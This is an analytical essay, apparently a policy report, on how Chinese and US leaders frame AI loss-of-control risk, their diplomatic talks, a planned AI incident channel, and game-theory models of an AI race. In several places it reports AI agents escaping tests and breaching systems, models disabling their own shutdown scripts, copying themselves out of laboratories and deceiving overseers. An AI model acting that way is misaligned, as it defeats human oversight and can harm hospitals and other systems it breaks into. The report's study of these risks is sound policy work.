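Xi's and Trump's statements are hard to compare directly, because Xi was reading a prepared speech to foreign guests and Trump was posting on social media during an argument at home. It is fairer to compare Xi's speech with the accord Trump signed two weeks after calling the warnings a scam. In the accord, companies promise to monitor the alignment of their models, a word Xi's speech does not use. But Trump's signature, like Xi's repeated phrase, is weak evidence of what he believes. Their requests to industry are more alike than their language suggests. Xi wants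 human control and more open source, Trump wants internal controls and an American victory, and neither asks companies to develop AI more slowly.

Trump and Chen also both rely on political leadership to keep AI safe. Trump's guardrail is a good president, and Chen's first remedy is the leadership of the Party. Chinese officials at least turn the principle into standards and tests, but neither leader explains how political authority would help once a model had learned to deceive the people who report to him.

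### China's answer to the call for a slowdown

The Chinese press replied to Amodei within a day. On 13 September the Global Times called his proposal a "Cold War playbook" for keeping China out and preserving Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". On 14 September China Daily called support for a slower pace from Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI a "coordinated play" and compared the three to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. It added that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

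Amodei's essay gives them some grounds for this. His second step is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and only the third includes authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", though he says the steps need not happen in order. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect models better against theft, and stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on answers from another developer's model. But he does not seem to want to exclude China for good, because the essay also describes four levels of possible agreement with the country, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express.

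Trump attacked the same proposals for the opposite reason. He claimed that China would gain if America restricted AI, while the Global Times claimed that America would gain if the world followed Amodei. Neither said much about whether Amodei was right about AI itself.

The Global Times did not dismiss the danger, however, and warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The argument is convenient for a Chinese newspaper, but it can persuade only readers who accept that AI could get out of control. It also has some merit, because Chinese developers who knew nothing about the Hugging Face attack would be more likely to repeat it.

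The foreign ministry seemed to change its tone overnight. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and serve no one. On 15 September he called for prompt safeguards to prevent AI from getting out of control. He also said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should play the main role.

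The two statements are compatible. In the first, Guo rejected a plan by American companies, and in the second he answered questions about the danger that the plan was meant to prevent. A government can think that a rival is exaggerating a danger to gain an advantage over it and still want protection from that danger. The ministry may also have noticed that "fearmongering" sounded careless while regulators were publishing a framework full of frightening examples. Either way, quoting only one of the statements will misrepresent the Chinese position.

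### Why the accounts differ

Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. His company works on AI safety from Beijing and Singapore, so he knows both groups well, but he also has an interest in finding common ground. The similarities between TC260 and Amodei support him, but his remark does not apply to Xi and Trump. The difference in ranking also matters. If two governments accept the same dangers but one puts propaganda first and the other puts losing the race first, neither may have much money left to test whether a model can be switched off.

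The political system explains part of the difference. It is the best explanation for Chen's concern with the Party's security, and it affects who gets heard. Coxon could leave his job and say publicly that his former colleagues feared extinction. A Chinese engineer who did the same would take a much greater risk, especially at a company whose staff need approval to travel. Americans may sound more frightened partly because those who are frightened can speak freely. But the system doesn't explain why American intelligence agencies dropped propaganda from their assessment, or why Chinese regulators write about deceptive models.

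China's position in the race is another explanation. A country that is slightly behind has good reason to reject a slowdown that would keep it there. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of such a race by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The model has two players, and the outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and how sure the players are that there is a prize. Both players may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the player behind races to catch up.

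The newspaper's columnist thinks that Amodei assumes the last of these and wants to solve it with export controls. In the model, however, the player behind stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, but not when it is short of chips. If this is right, a sincere Chinese fear of losing control would do more for American safety than another chip ban. The model also fits Trump better than the gap alone does. A leader with a comfortable lead could safely slow down, but not if he believes that the winner takes everything. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent apparently believes this too, since he said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". The model is still a simplification, because Amodei and Trump want different things even though they live in the same country and have the same rival.

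Chinese officials also seem to have more confidence in the state. Reuters found that they generally treat AI as powerful but governable through standards, regulation and oversight. They have some experience to support this. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, and many important products came out after the rules took effect that August. Having made the industry wait once, officials may believe they could do it again. But the delay involved products that their makers could control, so it shows that Beijing can control companies, not that it could control a model that has copied itself abroad. Chinese officials would also find it hard to say in public that the state could not manage something, so their confidence may partly reflect what they are expected to say.

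American developers put less faith in their government. Amodei thinks laws take too long and wants companies to start without them, and the accord leaves companies largely to regulate themselves. Opinion on open models divides in a similar way. Many Americans see a closed model as safer because its owner can restrict it. Chinese developers answer that defenders need models they can inspect and change. Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack supports this argument, because it used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, after more restricted American models had proved less useful.

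Public opinion is the hardest explanation to test. If ordinary Chinese people were more enthusiastic about AI than Americans, their leaders would have less reason to talk about disaster. But asking whether AI does more good than harm would not be enough to test this, since someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear later systems. A useful survey would have to ask people in both countries how likely it is that humans will be unable to stop an AI system. The Chinese version would need to use more than the word *shikong*, which alone might make respondents think of a malfunctioning delivery robot.

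Surveys of officials would tell us more about policy. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) presents a survey in which the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked policymakers, military planners and technical experts about timelines, thresholds and the probability of loss of control. The respondents could be more alarmed than their peers, because the Future of Life Institute supported the work and officials who already worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. It would be very useful to ask Chinese officials the same questions, since their private estimates could differ a good deal from the official line. But few of them would give a foreign pollster an estimate when Xi has not given one.

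## What talks between China and the United States have produced

Between October 2023 and November 2026, China and the United States produced one written promise about nuclear weapons, a plan for reporting AI incidents to each other, and a dialogue that the two governments call by different names. They argued about chips for most of that time. Officials who won't give pollsters an estimate of AI risk still have to decide what to ask of a foreign government, so the requests that Chinese diplomats made, and the answers they accepted, are another way to check what China's leaders say at home.

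### The Initiative, Bletchley and Geneva

Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of mostly developing countries that take part in China's infrastructure programme. The United States had tightened its limits on AI chip sales to China the day before, and the Initiative addresses both safety and this dispute. It calls on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control and, in a passage that MIRI quotes, supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold back other countries. A government could support all of these positions without ever having considered the risk of runaway AI.

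Two weeks later a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology attended Britain's summit at Bletchley Park, and China signed the closing declaration alongside the United States. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This is more specific about the technology than anything Xi has said in public, but Britain led the drafting, and China may not have chosen this wording itself. On the second day a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies to test new models before release.

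President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. The only round under Biden took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and refused to negotiate over export controls. The Chinese wanted the UN to be the main channel for global governance and complained about American restrictions on their industry. Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The two sides issued separate statements and set no date for another round.

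The two governments did better at the UN General Assembly. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop their AI capacity. Neither resolution is binding, so each government could please the other without taking on any obligation.

### One sentence about nuclear weapons

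On 16 November 2024, at their last meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their own accounts of the meeting.

The United States had already said in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for such decisions. The promise was a slightly bigger concession for China, which rarely discusses how it commands its nuclear forces and had suspended arms-control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Still, it is hard to imagine any Chinese leader, especially one as concerned with Party control as Xi, wanting to hand this decision to a machine.

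The sentence also leaves a large gap because it doesn't cover warning systems or the advice that leaders receive. An AI system could wrongly report incoming missiles, and a second system could recommend launching before they land. If a president read both messages and gave the order, a human would have decided and the promise would have been kept, even though the machines had caused the war. A broader agreement would have to cover both the warnings and the advice. In Seoul, two months before the Biden–Xi meeting, about sixty countries endorsed a "blueprint" for the responsible military use of AI, but China declined.

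### Washington withdraws, Beijing proposes an organisation

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement and the United States refused. Vice President JD Vance said hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and warned governments against partnering with authoritarian regimes. The closing statement was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable, so China's signature is very weak evidence about whether it fears losing control of the technology.

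In July Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should agree on a global governance framework "as soon as possible", as MIRI quotes him. He proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. The White House had published its plan for technological dominance three days earlier, and the contrast made Beijing look good. Li argued that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. An organisation founded on that argument has good reason to spread AI and no obvious reason to slow it down. The 29 countries that signed its founding agreement a year later could in principle also use it to share safety tests, though.

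On 24 September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. The day before, Trump had offered to lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons using an AI verification system, so the United States was not rejecting every agreement that involved AI. The American position also made it easier for Beijing to keep asking for a central role for the UN, because there was little risk that anyone would soon create a UN body strong enough to inspect Chinese laboratories.

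### How the leaders returned to AI in 2026

The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the two leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would include a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". His concern was about who uses AI, which was a convenient place to start because both governments can try to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals without giving up any advantage over each other.

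Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS expected the talks to be broader than those of 2024 and suggested topics such as AI's effect on youth employment. He also thought the atmosphere would be better if the two sides discussed chip exports in separate meetings.

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in the United States in September, shortly before Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry said the dialogue was part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two teams, and that the two sides discussed risks and public benefits and agreed to set up a channel for major AI emergencies.

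Trump and Xi announced the channel at the end of their summit on 25 September. The White House fact sheet, which AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes, also established a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

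The Chinese name is more accurate, because Trump's officials use "super intelligence" loosely. The American name doesn't mean that anyone has agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people. Trump didn't promise to slow down, either. Before the summit, he had written that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and claimed that this was China's position too. At the White House, Xi repeated that AI must always be under human control.

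### What the incident channel still needs

InfoCom, a Greek technology site, points out that the White House gave no date for the channel to open and did not explain which incidents would justify a call or what information each side would give the other.

If an AI agent at a Chinese laboratory escaped from a test and entered an American hospital's computers, Beijing could warn Washington only if the laboratory noticed and told its own government. Paul Triolo, now at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its big AI companies report serious incidents to it. The two governments would also need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and probably hire technical staff to handle the warnings.

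Triolo thinks a likely trigger for a call is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's threshold, Beijing would call as soon as it learned of the break-in, while under Chan's it might wait until the hospital had stopped working, by which time the agent could have copied itself elsewhere. A low threshold would be safer but would produce many more calls about minor accidents.

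The Americans would then have to decide whether to believe it was an accident. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks, and wants news of anything that affects nuclear command to reach both leaders quickly. To help the hospital, the laboratory would need to explain how the agent got in. That could reveal software flaws that Chinese intelligence would prefer to keep secret, and an American laboratory would face the same problem with American intelligence. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

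*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum could matter for AI too, because a cyberattack by an escaped AI agent might look like a military one in its first hours.

### Why it matters that trade officials lead

China's foreign ministry led the delegation to Geneva in 2024 but does not seem to lead now. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the "competent department" (主管部门), according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. She did not name the department, but it is most likely the commerce ministry, with He Lifeng above it, because that ministry had announced the September round and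 promised to continue the work under the trade mechanism.

This arrangement has advantages. A vice premier outranks the department head who led the team in Geneva, and he is better placed to settle the disagreements between ministries that Xi complained about in January. The trade mechanism also meets regularly, while the Geneva talks stopped after one round.

But trade negotiators are used to bargaining, and if AI safety is on the same agenda as chips, tariffs and rare earths, either side could withhold a safety measure until it gets something in return. The commerce ministry also drafted the October export rules, which treat China's best models largely as assets to protect. The experts on models that disable their own shutdown scripts are elsewhere, chiefly at the CAC, TC260 and the laboratories. If they don't attend, the Chinese team will have little to say about loss of control beyond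 Xi's approved phrases. The American team has a similar problem, since the treasury secretary leads it.

The talks also depend on the trade truce, which the two governments extended in September by only two months beyond 10 November. A new tariff war in January could easily end the safety dialogue.

### The exchange due in November

At a dinner in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped to use the next exchange to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to keep human judgment in command of the technology, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. This agenda, which came from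 the American side, includes loss of control in the narrow sense.

China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. In the remarks reported in 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) ("Bessent: US to hold key consultations with China on 'super intelligence' at APEC in Shenzhen"), he mentions technology only as a field for cooperation, alongside trade and culture.

United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and their teams were still settling the agenda and participants. No other known report gives that date. On 24 November, a Caixin article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still carried a caption saying the dialogue would take place that month. Abiri thought the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to Bessent's point about testing. The commerce ministry did not mention AI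 when a reporter asked about economic relations that month. Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels* reports that the ministry's spokesperson discussed a video meeting of the new trade council and a working group on agriculture.

As of 4 December, there were no known reports that the AI exchange had taken place or been postponed, and no list of participants. The two sides may have met quietly, or they may have postponed the exchange because Washington had just announced new chip restrictions. The dialogue has not yet led to any publication about the risks it is meant to discuss.

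Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he spoke only of major military operations. The first version would apply to every drone that chooses its own target, while the second might apply only to the order that starts a campaign. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death") asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once.

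The Chinese account doesn't settle the question. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz notes that the foreign ministry named no limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that neither government put the military agreement in a written statement. Both sides did put the much narrower understanding with Biden in writing.

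Trump went further than Bessent in one respect, saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He also told reporters that the two had agreed on some "joint guardrails", which he did not describe, but in the same press conference he repeated that whoever wins super intelligence wins.

### What unofficial talks have covered

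Scholars have discussed these subjects in far more detail than officials. Participants in the Tsinghua–Brookings talks have worked through terms such as "loss of control" one at a time, and a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought leading Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio proposed red lines for AI, including bans on systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and on systems misleading their developers. In Venice that September, the scientists asked governments to set up safety authorities that would work together on incident reporting and emergency plans.

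The channel of September 2026 resembles the Venice proposal, and Triolo's list of what the channel needs resembles it even more closely. The proposal is the best candidate for a Track II result that passed into official talks, but the resemblance doesn't prove influence. Governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months before the summit, so officials had little need for scientists to tell them that AI incidents could cross borders.

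The nuclear promise is a weaker example of what the talks have produced, because it was already American policy. The unofficial (Track II) talks have probably done more to prepare people than to write agreements. Sun, Chan and Sisson, who now explain the official talks to journalists, all work at the institutions that run the Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a discussion of practical ways forward that Brookings hosted in October. Technical staff will also have glossaries to use if the two governments ever send them to a meeting.

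### Free statements and costly steps

MIRI finds the Chinese record encouraging, and argues in a memo that China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. The memo is a useful answer to Americans who assume that Beijing would refuse to discuss the subject. It is less useful for predicting what Beijing would agree to, because a government that never intended to accept a limit on its AI could have made every official statement that MIRI quotes.

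Such statements also win China support among developing countries, whether or not its leaders are worried about AI. Xi launched the Initiative before an audience from these countries, and the Shanghai organisation promises them technology. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and in the same answer asked for a central role for the UN, where poorer countries have most of the votes.

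A statement that requires no sacrifice can still be believable if the speaker would gain little by lying. China would not benefit if an AI system started a nuclear war or if criminals obtained a model like Mythos, so its statements on those subjects deserve some trust. But because China also wants to catch up with American developers, its statement that it wants AI to stay under human control may not mean that it would hold back a strong model to achieve this. Only a step that required China to give something up could show whether it would.

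| Step | Cost to China | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | None | None |
| Promise on nuclear decisions, 2024 | Small: a rare public commitment about its nuclear forces | None, since its policy already required this |
| Paris statement, 2025 | None | It refused to sign and lost some goodwill |
| Incident channel, 2026 | None until it reports an accident of its own | None until it reports an accident of its own |
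| Understanding on military AI, 2026 | None, since its own account leaves it out | Little, since nobody has defined it |

Both governments have given up much more to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. American companies lose sales as a result, although Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could still buy under licence. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Earlier, five days after the September summit, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

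China will have to spend money on the Shanghai organisation, but this mainly buys influence and would make sense even if AI were perfectly safe, so the cost alone does not show concern about AI's risks. China's joint statement with the Netherlands in November raises a similar doubt. Elbalad, an Egyptian news site, reports that the two foreign ministers used it to support both international governance of military AI and continued dialogue on export controls. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose chipmaking machines China badly wants, so Beijing may have been more interested in export controls than in military AI.

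The incident channel could provide better evidence, because a government that used it would have to admit a failure to its main rival. So far the public has learned about escaped agents from other sources. Outside testers revealed how Moonshot's Kimi K3 had behaved, and Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been in China, the US government would have had to choose between telling the Chinese government about the breach and keeping quiet in the hope that it went unnoticed.

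## Which agreements the two views of risk could support

A government that kept quiet about such a breach would protect itself but reduce safety somewhat. It would face the same choice on a much larger scale if a rival asked it to limit its own AI. A simple model can illustrate what that choice depends on, though its numbers are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

### When holding back is worth it

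Suppose China and the United States can each restrain their most advanced AI or race to build it. The table shows what they gain if nothing goes wrong.

| | The United States restrains | The United States races |
|---|---|---|
| China restrains | Both gain 6 | China gains 0, the United States 10 |
| China races | China gains 10, the United States 0 | Both gain 4 |

If either country races, even alone, there is also a probability *p* that the race ends in loss of control. If that happens, both countries get −40 instead of the amounts in the table. Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), in the Global Times, makes the same assumption when it argues that no winner can escape AI's risks.

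If Beijing expects Washington to show restraint, it can be certain of 6 by showing restraint too. Racing would give it 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −40 with probability *p*, an average of 10 − 50*p*. Restraint is better only if 6 is more than 10 − 50*p*, which means *p* must be above 8 per cent.

If Beijing expects Washington to race, its own restraint no longer protects it. Holding back would bring it 0 without a disaster and −40 with one, an average of −40*p*, while racing would bring an average of 4 − 44*p*. Racing is better by 4 − 4*p*, which is more than zero unless disaster is certain. This assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer made disaster much more likely, holding back could make sense for Beijing even if Washington raced.

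When the risk is above 8 per cent, the best choice depends on what the other side will do. At a risk of 10 per cent, Beijing should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 78 per cent chance that Washington will too. At 20 per cent, a 35 per cent chance is enough.

A frightened government may still race if it thinks its rival is not frightened. Suppose Washington puts the risk at 20 per cent but believes Beijing puts it at 5. Washington would expect Beijing to race regardless, so it would race too. Its average result would be −4.8, compared with 6 if both had held back.

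American officials had reason to think this way after the talks in Geneva in 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four people who attended and reports that the Chinese team dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Xi's later remarks about loss of control could therefore be useful if they changed what Washington believes about Beijing, even though he gave up nothing by making them. Trump, in turn, gives Beijing reason to doubt that Washington takes the risk seriously when he calls such fears a scam.

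Each side would also want to check that the other was keeping its word. If inspection takes 3 from each country's payoff, through spending and exposed secrets, mutual restraint is worth only 3 and beats racing alone only if the risk is above 14 per cent. But if inspection let Washington discover a secret Chinese race at once and join it, Beijing would get only 4 − 44*p* by cheating, and restraint would be better once the risk passed about 2 per cent. Inspection that took two years to find a cheat would bring almost no benefit.

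An agreement to limit the race therefore requires both governments to believe the risk is high, know that the other believes it, and be able to accept the inspections. Many other agreements require less. Two governments have parallel interests if each would want the same measure for its own reasons, even if it thought AI could never escape human control.

In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an essay on Tsinghua CISS's website, Dong (2025) argues that defining AI risk has become a contest between countries, each of which prefers the definition that suits its strengths. Dong considers a single framework for AI risk neither achievable nor necessary, and wants countries to manage their differences instead. This is good advice where countries' interests are parallel, but it would not get two countries to stop racing, because a government that puts the risk at 5 per cent has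 no reason to hold back.

### What the documents have in common

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Researchers read the texts line by line in the original languages and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two of the researchers then graded how far the two countries agreed on each subject.

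| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting industry, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; simulated attacks on models |
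| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot projects |

The two sides agree most on things that any buyer of software would want. On dangerous capabilities, they came closest over chemical and biological weapons, but they focused on different things. CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's research academy, tested for hazardous chemicals as banned content, along with gambling and pornography. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused more on how much a model would help someone build a weapon, beyond what they could already find on the internet. The researchers found some concern in China about models that copy themselves or evade oversight, but much more discussion of such models in the United States.

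These results are already old, because the team collected its documents in April 2024, before TC260 had published any of its safety frameworks, and relied heavily on Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. The grades are judgements that two researchers reached by discussion, without formally testing whether others would grade the passages the same way. The study is still useful for choosing a first subject for a meeting, though Siddiqui and colleagues warn that the subjects countries agree on may not be the ones most worth discussing.

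### What rivals can safely study together

Cooperation can also be dangerous in itself. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) considered four ways joint safety research could backfire. It could make AI everywhere more capable, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They assessed these risks for work on verification, common protocols, shared infrastructure and evaluations. They argued from technical knowledge and past cases, ran no experiments, and did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation.

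They judged that it would be easier to cooperate on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification checks an existing claim, such as how much computing power a company used, whereas an evaluation may reveal a new ability that a rival could use. Shared computing infrastructure is riskier because people can use it for almost anything.

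The finding about verification is easy to misread, because engineers from rival countries can design an inspection method together without much danger, but using it means letting the rival's inspectors in. In arms control, countries have done both. American and Soviet scientists worked together during the Cold War on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory. This was acceptable to them because the treaty allowed only certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each government knew in advance how much the others would see.

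### Warnings about accidents

The two governments could agree to notify each other of AI incidents even if neither fears a machine takeover. Each would want a warning if the other's AI agent broke into its hospitals, and notification would leave both free to race, so parallel interests are enough. Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

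Officials still have to define an incident, since neither of the September announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives an example. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested that the two countries align their definitions and decide which incidents they must report. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Free Press Journal), which covers the forum, describes the channel's current status as unclear.

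Party control complicates the definition of an incident. TC260's emergency guidelines class large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security among the most serious incidents. If Beijing used that definition, it could demand an explanation whenever an American chatbot helped spread a rumour about the Party. Washington would refuse, and the two sides might stop answering each other's calls. A definition limited to unauthorised access and physical or economic damage would avoid this dispute.

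Fear of losing control matters when governments decide whether to report near misses. If a model tried to copy itself out of a Chinese laboratory and failed, nobody abroad would have been harmed, and Beijing would gain little by reporting it. Washington would have the same reason to stay silent about a failed escape from an American laboratory, especially if the model had been working on secret cyber operations. Each government would report such an event only if it thought something worse might follow and wanted the other to learn from it.

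### Nuclear command

Party control makes this agreement easier, and American presidents are no more willing than Xi to let software launch nuclear missiles. Bessent told CNBC, in discussing the wider understanding about military AI, that keeping a person involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. His claim holds better for nuclear weapons than for drones, because an army that waits for human approval before a drone strike could lose to one that doesn't.

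The existing promise does not cover the systems that detect missiles and advise leaders. Governments would not need to fear runaway AI to extend it either, because an obedient program can still mistake a flock of birds for an attack. Secrecy is the larger difficulty, because each country would have to reveal how its warning network works to prove that no AI system could send a false alarm straight to a president. A rival could use that information to deceive the network.

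Washington solved a similar problem in the early 1960s by giving the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because the devices were simple enough to explain without giving away how the weapons worked. A rule that two independent sensors must confirm an AI system's alarm would be about as simple. The American and Chinese militaries could exchange such rules without exchanging diagrams, though neither could then be sure the other was following them.

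### Terrorists and criminals

Both governments also have an interest in keeping dangerous models from non-state groups. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend official talks on this because companies and authorities in both countries already worry about the theft of model weights. Laboratories could agree on common ways to protect weights and on how an outsider could check that protection without seeing the weights. This would not require either country to slow its AI development.

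Chinese open-weight releases are the main obstacle, because anyone can download these models without having to steal them, and Beijing values the influence they bring. The two governments could agree that companies should test whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks before publishing its weights. Chinese officials might accept this more readily than a ban on open models, since they have already proposed banning exports of AI that attacks critical infrastructure.

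Washington also worries that the Chinese state itself will benefit. American experts could not tell Chinese laboratories which biological details a model must never reveal without disclosing some of what they know about making weapons. They would be even less willing to explain which cyberattacks they fear most. Bessent called Chinese AI models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said America's technological lead was the best defence against them.

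The two governments may also disagree about who counts as a terrorist. Beijing could include exiled dissidents, while Washington could include hackers it suspects of working for the Chinese state. Protecting model weights from theft does not require them to settle this, because the same security measures apply to everyone.

### Tests

Whether rivals can share tests depends on what the tests measure. Both countries sell AI abroad, so they have a commercial interest in common tests of reliability, and Siddiqui and colleagues suggest leaving these to technical standards bodies. Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to share because a good tester tries to get the best possible performance from a model, and a technique that brought out its full ability to hack would be just as useful to an attacker. In a harmless example from Bucknall and colleagues, asking models to "think step by step" improved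 their results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products.

Tests of whether a model stops when told to, or behaves differently when nobody seems to be watching, fall between these extremes. They reveal little about weapons or computer networks. But a government that considers runaway AI an academic problem won't spend much on them, so an agreement on such tests would require at least some shared fear of loss of control. TC260's description of models that disable their own shutdown scripts suggests that Chinese regulators would be interested in them.

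Each side would have to leave something out. Chinese officials test mainly for political content, and American companies could hardly help them improve those tests. The American government has not published its framework for reviewing frontier models, so Bessent's "best practices" might be very general. Publishing the tests would also let developers train models to pass them, but the two countries could share the method and keep the questions secret.

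Sam Bresnick of CSET told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home. Such a conversation could correct the kind of false belief that makes both sides race in the model.

### Evaluators inside laboratories

China and the United States could each put independent evaluators in their own laboratories, as Amodei wants, without an agreement between them. It would be harder for one country to rely on the other's evaluators. American documents generally treat independent audits as good in themselves. The Chinese documents that Siddiqui and colleagues read more often treat outside auditors as an option for companies that can't do the audits themselves. A draft law by Chinese legal scholars would let developers of critical AI assess their own systems once a year.

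An evaluator in Beijing could be independent of Alibaba or DeepSeek but would find it much harder to be independent of the Party. If the evaluator found that a favoured company was hiding a dangerous model, the authorities could decide that nobody abroad should know. The US government would have little reason to trust a report that found no problems, especially while the staff of Chinese laboratories need approval to travel.

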